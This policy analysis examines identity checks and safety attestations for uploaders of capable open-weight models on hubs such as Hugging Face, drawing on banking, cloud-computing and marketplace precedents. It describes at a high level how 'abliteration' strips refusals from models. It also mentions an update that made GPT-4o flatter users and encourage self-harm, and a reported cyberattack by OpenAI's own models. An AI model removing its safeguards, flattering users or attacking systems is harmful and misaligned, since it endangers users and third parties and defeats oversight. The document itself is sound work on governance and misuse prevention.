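# Attestations and identity checks for people who upload capable AI models

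## What happens now when someone uploads a model?

A trained AI model is a set of files made up mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. People publish open weights mainly on websites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and Civitai. Most hubs let anybody with an account post a model, usually without proof of who they are or of what tests the model passed. Some proposals would have people who upload capable models sign an attestation, a statement about the model's tests, safeguards and intended uses. Others would have them prove who they are, which is called identity verification.

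A check at upload is about the last one that can apply to every later copy of a model, because nobody can reliably undo an upload. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because every downloaded copy keeps working whatever OpenAI does. Developers also cannot monitor how people use those copies, and anyone who has the weights can switch off filters that came with them or retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

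The person who uploads a model is often not its original developer, the organisation that trained the base model. An uploader may have made a derivative model by fine-tuning the base on new data, merging it with another model or compressing it to run on a smaller machine. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes an early case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, trained it further on over 130 million posts from a notorious 4chan message board, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model. Its chief executive at first offered to leave it up with more disclaimers and fewer one-click features, but staff later blocked access altogether. Kilcher, not EleutherAI, had made the decisions that caused the trouble. Other uploaders change nothing.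 In 2025 users re-uploaded to Hugging Face about 5,000 image models of real people that Civitai had banned, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### An upload on Hugging Face, step by step

Hugging Face is the largest hub. More than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models, according to Nvidia's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

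An uploader first opens an account. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow any person aged 13 or over and any registered legal entity to do this. The site asks for an email address, a password, a username and a full name, all of which "must be accurate and valid" under the terms. The clauses on accounts don't mention identity documents or any other way of checking the name.

The uploader then sends the files from the command line or through a web form. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says the form asks for the owner of the repository (a person or an organisation), a name for the model, whether it is public or private, and a licence. The licence sets the terms on which others may use the model, but Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says uploaders can leave the field blank for now. The company also offers an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload and the paperwork.

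An uploader describes a model in its model card, the page that accompanies the files. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends that the card cover the model's intended uses, training data, benchmark results, limitations and biases, and that a derivative name its parent in a field called "base_model". All of this is advice, and the quality of cards varies a good deal. Uploaders can also add evaluation results in a standard format, with the benchmark, the score, the date and a link to the source. Other users may submit scores too, which are given a "community" badge. A related project, Evaluation Cards, puts a checkmark on results submitted through the developer's own organisation account. Its *Get a verified checkmark* explains that the mark means the numbers come "straight from the source". The mark does not show that anyone repeated the test.

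An uploader who worries about misuse can turn on gating, which makes people accept conditions before they download the model. The checklist recommends gating for models with "dual-use concerns", meaning models that could serve harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. Gating is optional, and its conditions bind the people who download the model, not the uploader.

Then the automatic scans run. Hugging Face describes three, which look for known malware, malicious code hidden in "pickle" files (a Python format that can execute commands when a program opens it), and passwords and access keys the uploader left in by accident. Scanners from outside security firms also check for malicious code. If a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says "we advise you to remove the suspicious file". These scans protect the downloader's computer. None of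 them runs the model to test what it can do or whether it refuses harmful requests, so a model that writes effective ransomware would pass if its own files were clean.

After publication the hub relies heavily on complaints. Any user can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion on its page.

Hugging Face therefore checks the files for known malicious code but does not verify the uploader's name, the model's parentage, the training data, the test scores, the state of the safeguards or the intended use. The content policy does require users, before they upload, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, an archive of platform policies, labels this clause as a duty of Australian users. The clause does not require users to report which steps they took.

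### Other hubs, and what "verified" means

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compares the documented security rules of five model hubs. The study focuses on malicious code that runs when a user loads a model, so "review" in its comparison means review of contributions and their code. None of the five hubs documents a test for dangerous abilities.

| Hub | Who can publish | Review before publication | Automatic scans |
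|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any user | No human review | Malware, malicious code, leaked secrets |
| ModelScope | Any user | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Any user | None documented | None documented |
| OpenCSG | Any user | Optional content moderation | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose submission a maintainer accepts | Yes, by maintainers | None documented |

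Only OpenMMLab has people review every contribution before publishing it, and it holds 16 repositories. Hugging Face receives thousands of new models a day, which Siddiq and colleagues consider too many for manual review to be practical. OpenMMLab is therefore weak evidence that a large hub could review every model before publishing it.

Hugging Face also puts a "verified" badge on some organisations' pages. It regularly reviews organisations' email domains and awards the badge if everything looks good, according to a reply to KhalidF's question on the company's forum, *Organization email domain pending verification*. The badge is thus evidence that the account belongs to whoever controls, for example, a company's web domain. Siddiq and colleagues stress that the badge certifies an organisation's identity and is not a security audit, and they describe how an attacker who hijacks a trusted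 account could spread a tampered model under its badge.

It is unclear whether Chinese hubs require uploaders to give their real names. SWIFT's *推送模型* ("Pushing models"), a guide for users of a fine-tuning toolkit, says that uploading to ModelScope requires a registered account and an access token, and doesn't mention a legal name. A third-party guide, LobeChat's *ModelScope*, says that anyone who wants to call models through ModelScope's programming interface must link an account with Alibaba Cloud, the company behind the hub. That rule applies to using models, and doesn't show what uploaders must do or what Alibaba Cloud checks. Siddiq and colleagues class ModelScope as "no verification", but they were assessing trust in models and code, so the label doesn't show whether uploaders must give a real name.

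### Why the question has become pressing

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tags mark safeguard-removed models, which are derivatives modified to stop refusing harmful requests. "Abliteration" builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can control whether it refuses, and that removing this part makes the model far more likely to answer. Heretic is a tool that removes refusals for the user. The tagged models were roughly one in 450 of those on the site that month. The count depends on tags that uploaders choose themselves, and it includes both strong and weak models.

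Hugging Face's rules do not clearly forbid models without refusals. The policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricts "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general-purpose model without refusals will help with an attack, but its uploader can say he did not design it for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

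Enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November, this one behind an access gate. Another account's GLM-5.3 derivative, described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still up. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others. If it removed the model because of its name, an uploader can avoid the rule by choosing a less explicit name.

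The evidence on image models is more detailed. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the watchdog AI Forensics studied Spaces, small web applications on Hugging Face that let visitors run a model in the browser. It collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. The language model found that 3% checked their outputs and none checked users' inputs. AI Forensics then asked the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Finally, it set up its own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and logged the requests. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the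 picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but that seems too confident. The figure comes from one week on a few new Spaces, a model did the sorting with human checks on only a subset, and visitors to an unknown Space may differ from other visitors. The findings about missing filters and the seven compliant models are firmer. They also concern a narrower problem than open weights as a whole. Hugging Face runs the Spaces on its own machines, so it could in principle inspect what passes through them, but it cannot do this once somebody has downloaded a model.

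Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face to ask what "review and approval process" it applied before a hosted tool became public. Her letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, also cites the company's reported position that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform is not technically possible. A week later, AI Forensics updated *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to report that it had built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces for the ability to make such images, and had run it on the site. The prototype falls well short of a system for the whole platform, but it weakens the claim of impossibility, at least for testing Spaces one at a time.

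On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out a cyberattack on the company (Fortune, 2026). The deal has not closed, though some coverage describes it as complete. The US Justice Department is looking into it (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*), and on December 4 Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). In his announcement, Huang promises that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform" for every model builder and mentions safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could improve, but he does not address who may upload or on what terms. Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no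 change to it as of October 21, 2026, seven weeks after the announcement.

### Attestation, identity and "capable"

An attestation, as proposed for hubs, is a signed statement of fact or intent that the uploader makes to the hub and is held responsible for if it proves false. Hugging Face already has something similar for ownership, since uploaders who accept its terms "represent and warrant" that they own what they post or have the right to post it. The proposals would add statements about safety. Identity verification means checking that an account belongs to a particular real person or registered organisation.

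Attestations and identity checks can exist without each other. Audnai states that, in its own tests, the gated GLM-5.3 derivative refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. If the hub had required that figure for upload and deleted accounts that gave a false one, the figure would be an attestation, and still nobody would need to know Audnai's legal name. It would also be an honest attestation about an unsafe model, since the low refusal rate is the selling point. Conversely, a company with a verified badge can post a model with a nearly empty card. The hub then has evidence of who is behind the account but no statement about the model.

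A rule has to define which models are "capable", since nobody proposes to put every hobbyist's translation model through these checks. There are three obvious criteria. The first is measured ability. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, but somebody has to run and pay for such a test. The second is the computing power spent on training. The original developer knows this figure, but it is a poor guide to what a derivative can do, because removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power. The third is descent, so that anything derived from a capable model also counts as capable. This would cover the copies of GLM-5.3 that have had their safeguards removed, without a new test for each, but only if the hub knows a model's parent, and at present it learns that mostly from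 a field that the uploader fills in.

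## Where do know-your-customer checks come from, and do they carry over to model uploads?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Governments wanted to stop criminals from moving money through accounts in false names, so they made banks find out who their customers were. The main US law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened with the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001. In AI policy, most KYC proposals have concerned companies that rent out computing power. Applying KYC to model hubs would extend it further, and hubs lack some of what makes it work in banks.

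### How a bank does it

When a company asks to open an account, the bank collects its name, address and registration documents and checks them against official records. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company or owns a large part of it (at least 25% under US rules). Without this step, a criminal could hide behind a shell company, which exists only on paper. The bank also rates each customer's risk and investigates riskier customers more closely, for example by asking where their money comes from. After the account opens, the bank watches for transactions that don't fit the customer's stated business. It reports suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, and keeps records so that investigators can trace the customer later.

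These duties had little effect until regulators enforced them, as Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and compliance was low. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from banks rose sharply. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts, which lawyers call "structuring". Congress later made structuring itself a crime.

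Banking KYC is also expensive, and it depends on cooperation between countries. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. These figures cover more than identity checks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and lists the countries that fail to meet them. Even so, shell companies remain a problem. In 2024, FinCEN began requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 it exempted those formed in the US.

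### The proposal for computing power

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers, which supply the computing power for training and running AI models, to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Most of these providers are cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, that rent out machines in their data centres. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also cover hardware suppliers and technology companies that train models on their own machines.

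The scheme would apply only to very large projects. A provider would add up the arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips could perform and start the checks when the total approached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of about the computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have reached the threshold in 2023, and all of them could have afforded to comply. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods let developers get the same results from less computation.

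A customer above the threshold would give the provider much of what a bank asks for, including proof of incorporation, a tax number, lists of directors and board members, and the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. The customer would also describe in general terms its planned use of the computing power. The provider would check these details against government registries and then monitor the customer's overall use. For example, it might notice that a customer who had said it would only run finished models seemed to be training a new one.

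The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing power than leading models normally need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

Egan and Heim considered cloud computing a good control point because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas the US government cannot recall an exported chip or control how it is used. Providers also already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data.

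*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the proposal and gave compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by limiting access. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably tell from basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model and how much computation the customer had used. But the provider cannot confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation without seeing the customer's private code and data. A cloud provider could therefore establish who trained a model but still be unable to check a claim about its safety tests.

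### The unfinished US rule

The US government began work on know-your-customer checks for cloud companies out of concern about hacking. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Officials said that foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this work to AI, calling for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

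The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required every US provider of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources on which customers can run their own software, to have a written customer identification programme. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have had to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. They could have chosen their own methods, and would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

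Under the AI part, a provider that knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a covered model would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. Its report would have identified the customer and given the estimated computation, the start and end dates, and the customer's measures for protecting the finished weights from theft. The department would have set the technical threshold separately.

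The proposal would also have required an attestation from the cloud provider, not the customer. Each year, the provider would have certified that its programme complied with the rule and stated how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could have brought civil penalties, or criminal ones if the provider acted knowingly.

Much of the criticism concerned scope. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, argued that the definition was vague enough to cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. It also pointed out that providers would have to check everyone to find out who is foreign, so a rule about foreigners would in practice reach Americans too. ITIF, a think tank, made the same point in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), explaining that a foreign customer could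 otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American.

The coalition also cited much higher costs than the government did. BIS assumed that an operations manager would spend about 20 minutes on each customer, at a cost of $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Checking 10,000 customers would cost $390,000 at the first rate and $5 million to $45 million at the second. Neither is a good guide to what a hub would pay. Twenty minutes seems too short for checking business papers in an unfamiliar language, while a bank's review often includes working out who owns a company, which is unnecessary for one person with a passport.

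The most serious objection was that the checks would miss the people they were meant to catch. ITIF expected hackers to use stolen identities, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had verified. Both groups cited a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. The committee's members are executives of telecommunications and technology companies, some of which would have had to carry out the checks, so its conclusion isn't independent evidence. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition was right that Commerce had no reliable data on how much abuse the checks would prevent.

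One of the coalition's requests was that providers be allowed to rely on their customers' certifications about AI models when deciding whether they had a training run to report. The industry thus preferred a signed statement to an investigation. This makes sense for a company that wants to limit its own liability, but a customer who meant to hide a training run could sign a false statement.

Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order, the original basis for the AI reports, in January 2025, but his own 2021 order still provides a basis for the identity checks.

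The government has since turned to export controls. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely. It took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

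This rule partly serves as a KYC requirement, because data-centre operators must find out who ultimately owns their large customers. But it is much narrower than the 2024 proposal and does not apply to people who upload models. It also removed a January 2025 export control on the weights of some advanced models. That control had never covered weights that were already public.

### What each step would mean on a hub

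The table compares the steps of banking KYC with the 2024 cloud proposal and a possible version for hubs. The last column is an extrapolation, not an existing rule.

| Step | Bank | Cloud provider (2024 proposal) | Model hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Names, addresses and official documents | Contact, payment and internet details from all; verification of foreigners | Verified identity for uploaders of capable models |
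| Find the real owner | People who control the company or own 25% | Same test | Whoever controls an organisation's account, or asked somebody else to upload |
| Rate the risk | Business, country, source of money | Type of service and account | The model's abilities, the state of its safeguards, the uploader's earlier removals |
| Watch for changes | Transactions | Signs of abuse; new owners | New versions, re-uploads and altered model cards |
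| Report | Suspicious activity, to FinCEN | Large foreign training runs, to Commerce | No agency has the job of receiving such reports |
| Keep records | Usually five years after the account closes | Two years after closure or last use | Identity, attestation and a digital fingerprint of the file |

Identification carries over most easily, because a hub could ask for the same documents as a bank. This may or may not reduce abuse, and researchers have tested how easily people get past such checks. Risk rating might even work better on a hub than in a bank, because the hub can assess the model as well as the person.

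Record-keeping for model uploads needs more thought. The two-year retention period for cloud providers starts when the customer stops using the account, and by then the service has ended. Copies of a model can stay in use for much longer. If a hub deleted an uploader's details two years after the account closed, it might have nothing to give an investigator if someone misused the model in the third year.

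Reporting carries over least well from banks to model hubs. FinCEN has staff and legal powers for handling banks' reports and can compare reports from many banks. A hub that suspected an uploader of lying about a model could tell the police or remove the model, but it would have no obvious place to send a routine report.

### Where a hub differs from a cloud provider

Egan and Heim's main argument for controlling cloud computing counts against controlling uploads. They preferred controls on the cloud to controls on chip exports because nobody can recall an exported chip. Nobody can recall published weights either, and anyone can easily copy them. A cloud provider that makes a mistake when a customer signs up can correct it once the customer behaves suspiciously. A hub that made a similar mistake with an uploader could by then do little more than take down the model's page.

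A hub would therefore have to finish its checks before the model went public. This would delay honest uploaders, and monitoring, which banks rely on heavily, would achieve little. The remaining benefits would be deterrence and a name for investigators to start from.

US export law drew a similar line for years. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains, the government treated it as an export when a company made software available for download abroad. It took the view that no export occurred if foreigners merely used software on an American server and could not download it. The reasoning was about who ends up holding the software, and on a hub that is the downloader. (Software that anyone may download is largely exempt from these controls, so the distinction does not itself restrict open weights.)

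Cloud companies and model hubs also differ in whether they take payment. Cloud companies told the Commerce Department in 2021 that they normally required an email address and a means of payment, so they already had a link to a bank that had checked the customer. Uploading a public model is often free, and a hub may have only an email address. This makes KYC harder to apply to uploads but doesn't rule it out. The 2024 proposal expressly included free and trial services, and it might have covered Hugging Face's Spaces, which run users' code on the company's machines. Plain storage of model files fits the proposal's definition less well, because the definition requires that customers be able to run software on the service.

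A cloud provider can also add up chip-hours, whereas a hub receives only a finished file. The file's size gives a fair idea of how many weights the model has, but not of how much computation went into training it. Like any rule based on computing power, Egan and Heim's threshold would also miss somebody who only removed a model's refusals.

The two kinds of KYC reach different people, so neither can replace the other. Cloud checks identify the few people who train large models from scratch. Most of them already publish under their own names, so verifying them again at upload would add little. Hub checks would mainly affect the much larger group who modify or re-upload other people's models. Someone who re-uploads a banned model has trained nothing, so a cloud provider would have no reason to check them. A criminal who modifies a model at home and keeps it would never go through a hub's checks.

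A hub can examine the models its customers upload, which gives it an advantage over a cloud provider. ITIF objected to the comparison with banking because banks see what is in a transaction, while cloud companies generally cannot see what their customers are doing. A hub could run an evaluation and compare the result with the uploader's claims, as could anyone else who downloads the file. This would cost money, and a single test can miss a great deal. Still, because claims about a model can be tested, KYC for uploads looks more promising in combination with such claims than as an identity check alone.

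Evasion would carry over to model uploads too. An uploader can publish an adapter instead of a complete model. An adapter is a much smaller file that changes how a base model behaves when the user loads both. If the rules covered only complete models, somebody could post an adapter that removes refusals and tell users where to find the base model. This resembles structuring because each part looks harmless and the effect comes from combining them. A rule based on descent could cover adapters if the hub could tell which model they were made for.

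### Online marketplaces are a closer parallel

Model hubs resemble online marketplaces in that outsiders supply what the public gets from them. Two laws already require marketplaces to identify their sellers, and the European one also requires a signed promise from them.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms on which consumers can buy from traders, except most small ones. Before a trader may offer anything to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain:

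- the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification;
- payment account details;
- the trade register and registration number, if the trader has one;
- a self-certification in which the trader commits to offer only products or services that comply with EU law.

The platform must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or documents from the trader. It doesn't have to guarantee the result, and the trader is liable for the accuracy of the information. If the platform later has reason to think something is wrong, it must ask for a correction and suspend a trader who doesn't make one. It keeps the information securely until six months after its relationship with the trader ends, then deletes it. Consumers can see the trader's contact details,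 registration and self-certification, but not the identity document or payment details.

This is the nearest existing precedent for combining an identity check with an attestation at upload, but the attestation is weak. Traders promise only to obey the law, without claiming anything about a particular product, and a dishonest trader loses little by making that promise. If uploaders had to state which tests a model passed and with what scores, the hub would have claims that somebody could check.

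As it stands, Article 30 would not cover most uploads. A "trader" is somebody acting for business or professional purposes, so a hobbyist who gives away a model is not one. A hub that offers only free downloads probably isn't a marketplace under the article either. To cover these uploads, lawmakers would have to extend the duty to people who aren't selling anything.

Under the US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, checks start later and sellers don't have to promise anything about the goods. The Act covers sellers who, in any 12 months of the previous two years, made at least 200 separate sales of new goods on a marketplace and took in at least $5,000. Within ten days of a seller reaching that level, the marketplace must collect the seller's name, bank account number, tax number, and a working email address and telephone number. A seller that is a business must also provide an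 official document, such as a representative's identity card or a tax form that shows its name and address. The marketplace has another ten days to verify these details. Each year the seller must certify that they are still correct or update them, and the marketplace must suspend sellers who fail to do so after notice.

Sellers with at least $20,000 a year in revenue on the marketplace must also disclose their name, address and contact details to buyers. Those who work from home may show only their country and, where applicable, their state, though the marketplace still has their full address. Congress thus accepted that a platform can know more about a person than the public does, which would matter a lot to uploaders who use pseudonyms.

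The INFORM Act's threshold would suit models poorly. Waiting for 200 sales before checking a seller makes sense for counterfeit handbags, because the marketplace can still prevent later sales. If a hub waited for 200 downloads, 200 copies of the model would already be out before it checked the uploader. Article 30's requirement to check first suits uploads better.

There is little public evidence on how well either law works. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced that the marketplace Temu would pay $2 million to settle allegations under the INFORM Act. The case was about how Temu presented sellers' details and the means of reporting suspicious activity, not about sellers with false identities. In June 2025 the European Commission made a set of commitments by AliExpress legally binding, including better tracing of traders. Both cases show that regulators will act against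 a platform that neglects its duties, but not how many dishonest sellers pass the checks, which is the figure a hub would most want to know.

Marketplaces also have leverage over their sellers that hubs lack over uploaders. A suspended seller loses income, and the marketplace may be holding some of his money. Somebody who gives away a model under a new account may lose only a reputation and some followers. The buyer of a faulty charger also has a reason to complain, whereas somebody who downloads a model without safeguards usually got what he wanted, and any harm falls on somebody else, who may never learn which model was involved.

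### Nobody seems to have written a complete scheme

No complete KYC scheme for model uploads appears to have been published. Egan and Heim list the details to collect from a company, the 2024 proposal includes rules for records and yearly certification, and Article 30 combines identification with a signed statement, but none of them addresses the questions specific to a hub. A complete scheme would have to settle which derivatives and adapters count as capable, and whether someone who re-uploads an unchanged file must pass the same checks as the person who made it. It would also need an agency to receive reports and a record-keeping period suited to files with no expiry date.

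A hub that checked uploaders' identities would also have to deal with the models already online. Article 30 gave marketplaces 12 months to obtain the missing information from existing traders and required them to suspend any who hadn't supplied it by then. If a hub did the same, it would have to take down capable models whose uploaders had died, lost interest or lost access to their accounts, including some that other people's software still downloads every day.

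## What would an uploader certify?

An attestation for a capable model would cover the evaluations run on it, its safeguards and the uploader's intended uses. Nobody seems to have written a standard form for hubs, but several proposals contain parts of one. The wording matters a lot, because an uploader can truthfully sign a vague statement about almost any model.

### Evaluations run

A statement about an evaluation is true if somebody ran the named test on the files in the upload, in the way described, and got the reported result. An uploader could make up a result, but could more easily report a real one for something else by mistake, such as an earlier version, the base model, or the model as it runs behind the developer's own filters. To rule this out, the statement needs a hash of the files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash.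 The hub can recalculate it to confirm that the uploader signed for these exact files, though a matching hash does not show that the test result is right.

The best list of the other details is in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency. Developers would describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, including the data, the prompts, the settings that control how the model generates answers, and any other model that graded those answers. If they hired a red team to try to get past the safeguards, they would also record the team's expertise, access to the model and available time. Because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe, NIST recommends that evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model, for example by rewriting prompts or fine-tuning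 it, and take account of any attacker who could try harder.

Uploaders who report test results also need to state whether the safeguards were on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested four leading models of the time on chemistry that could help with weapons. They estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions, which models almost never refuse, and used 39 open-ended requests to estimate willingness to help. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests, a rough figure because it represents only four to six answers. But o1 scored 70–75% for accuracy and Gemini about 45%, so refusal rates alone would have made o1 look no more dangerous than Gemini, even though o1 knew more. Knowledge matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove the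 refusals.

A hub could not reasonably require every uploader to report results from "before safeguards". The original developer may have a version that was never trained to refuse, but a hobbyist would have to remove the model's safeguards just to run the test. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem, at least for testing knowledge.

Even large companies have reported their tests vaguely. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which said Meta had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". A reader cannot tell which tests Meta ran, how much uplift it would have counted as meaningful, or whether the model had its safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails",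 but the models still refused some requests.

Some details have to stay private, because a full account of a weapons test could help somebody build the weapon. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies say publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold and give the full results to a government institute. A hub could publish a short result and keep the rest in a confidential attachment, but somebody qualified would have to read the attachment.

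A precise form would still allow selective reporting. An uploader could run ten tests and report only the three best results without making a false statement. The hub could prevent some of this by choosing the tests itself.

### Safeguards applied

"We applied safeguards" may mean that the developer took some step or that the step worked. NIST treats these separately, with a list of safeguards and a summary of the evidence that they are effective. An attestation should also separate them. For example, it can list training the model to refuse harmful requests as a step the developer took, but the share of those requests the model refuses is a test result and needs all the details above.

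The statement also has to be limited to safeguards in the uploaded files. NIST's examples of safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse. Both affect the weights, so they come with the download. NIST also lists software around the model that detects and blocks misuse. A company that runs such software on its own service could truthfully say that its model has this safeguard, even though people who download the weights don't get it.

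The most useful question about a derivative may be whether its uploader weakened the safeguards. An uploader who did so by accident may not know, and such accidents seem to be common. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public derivatives of small models on five sets of harmful requests. Of seven derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six scored between 1 and 14 points out of 100 lower on safety than their parent, and one scored 6 points higher. A derivative tuned for code lost 3 points, more than the one labelled "abliterated", which lost 2. Derivatives of a second small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average drop in safety. Han and Takahashi tested few models, all with about one or two billion weights, and favoured well-documented ones, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to capable models. But the results show that an uploader can't assume the parent's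 safety results still hold for a derivative.

The form could therefore ask about both what the uploader did and what he knows: "Did you change this model so that it would refuse less?" and "Have you tested whether it now refuses less?" The person who made the coding model could truthfully answer no to both.

### Intended uses

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that developers list a model's main intended uses, its intended users and the uses it is not meant for. This list helps people who are choosing a model and have no reason to distrust its developer. It is less useful for holding an uploader to account, because it describes the uploader's intentions, and a general-purpose model is suitable for nearly anything. A statement such as "for research and education only" commits the uploader to very little. Others could show it to be false only if the uploader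 had said or done something inconsistent with it, such as advertising the model to criminals.

The form could instead ask for facts that bear on intent, such as what tasks the uploader trained the model for, what data they used, how they have advertised it, and what the licence allows.

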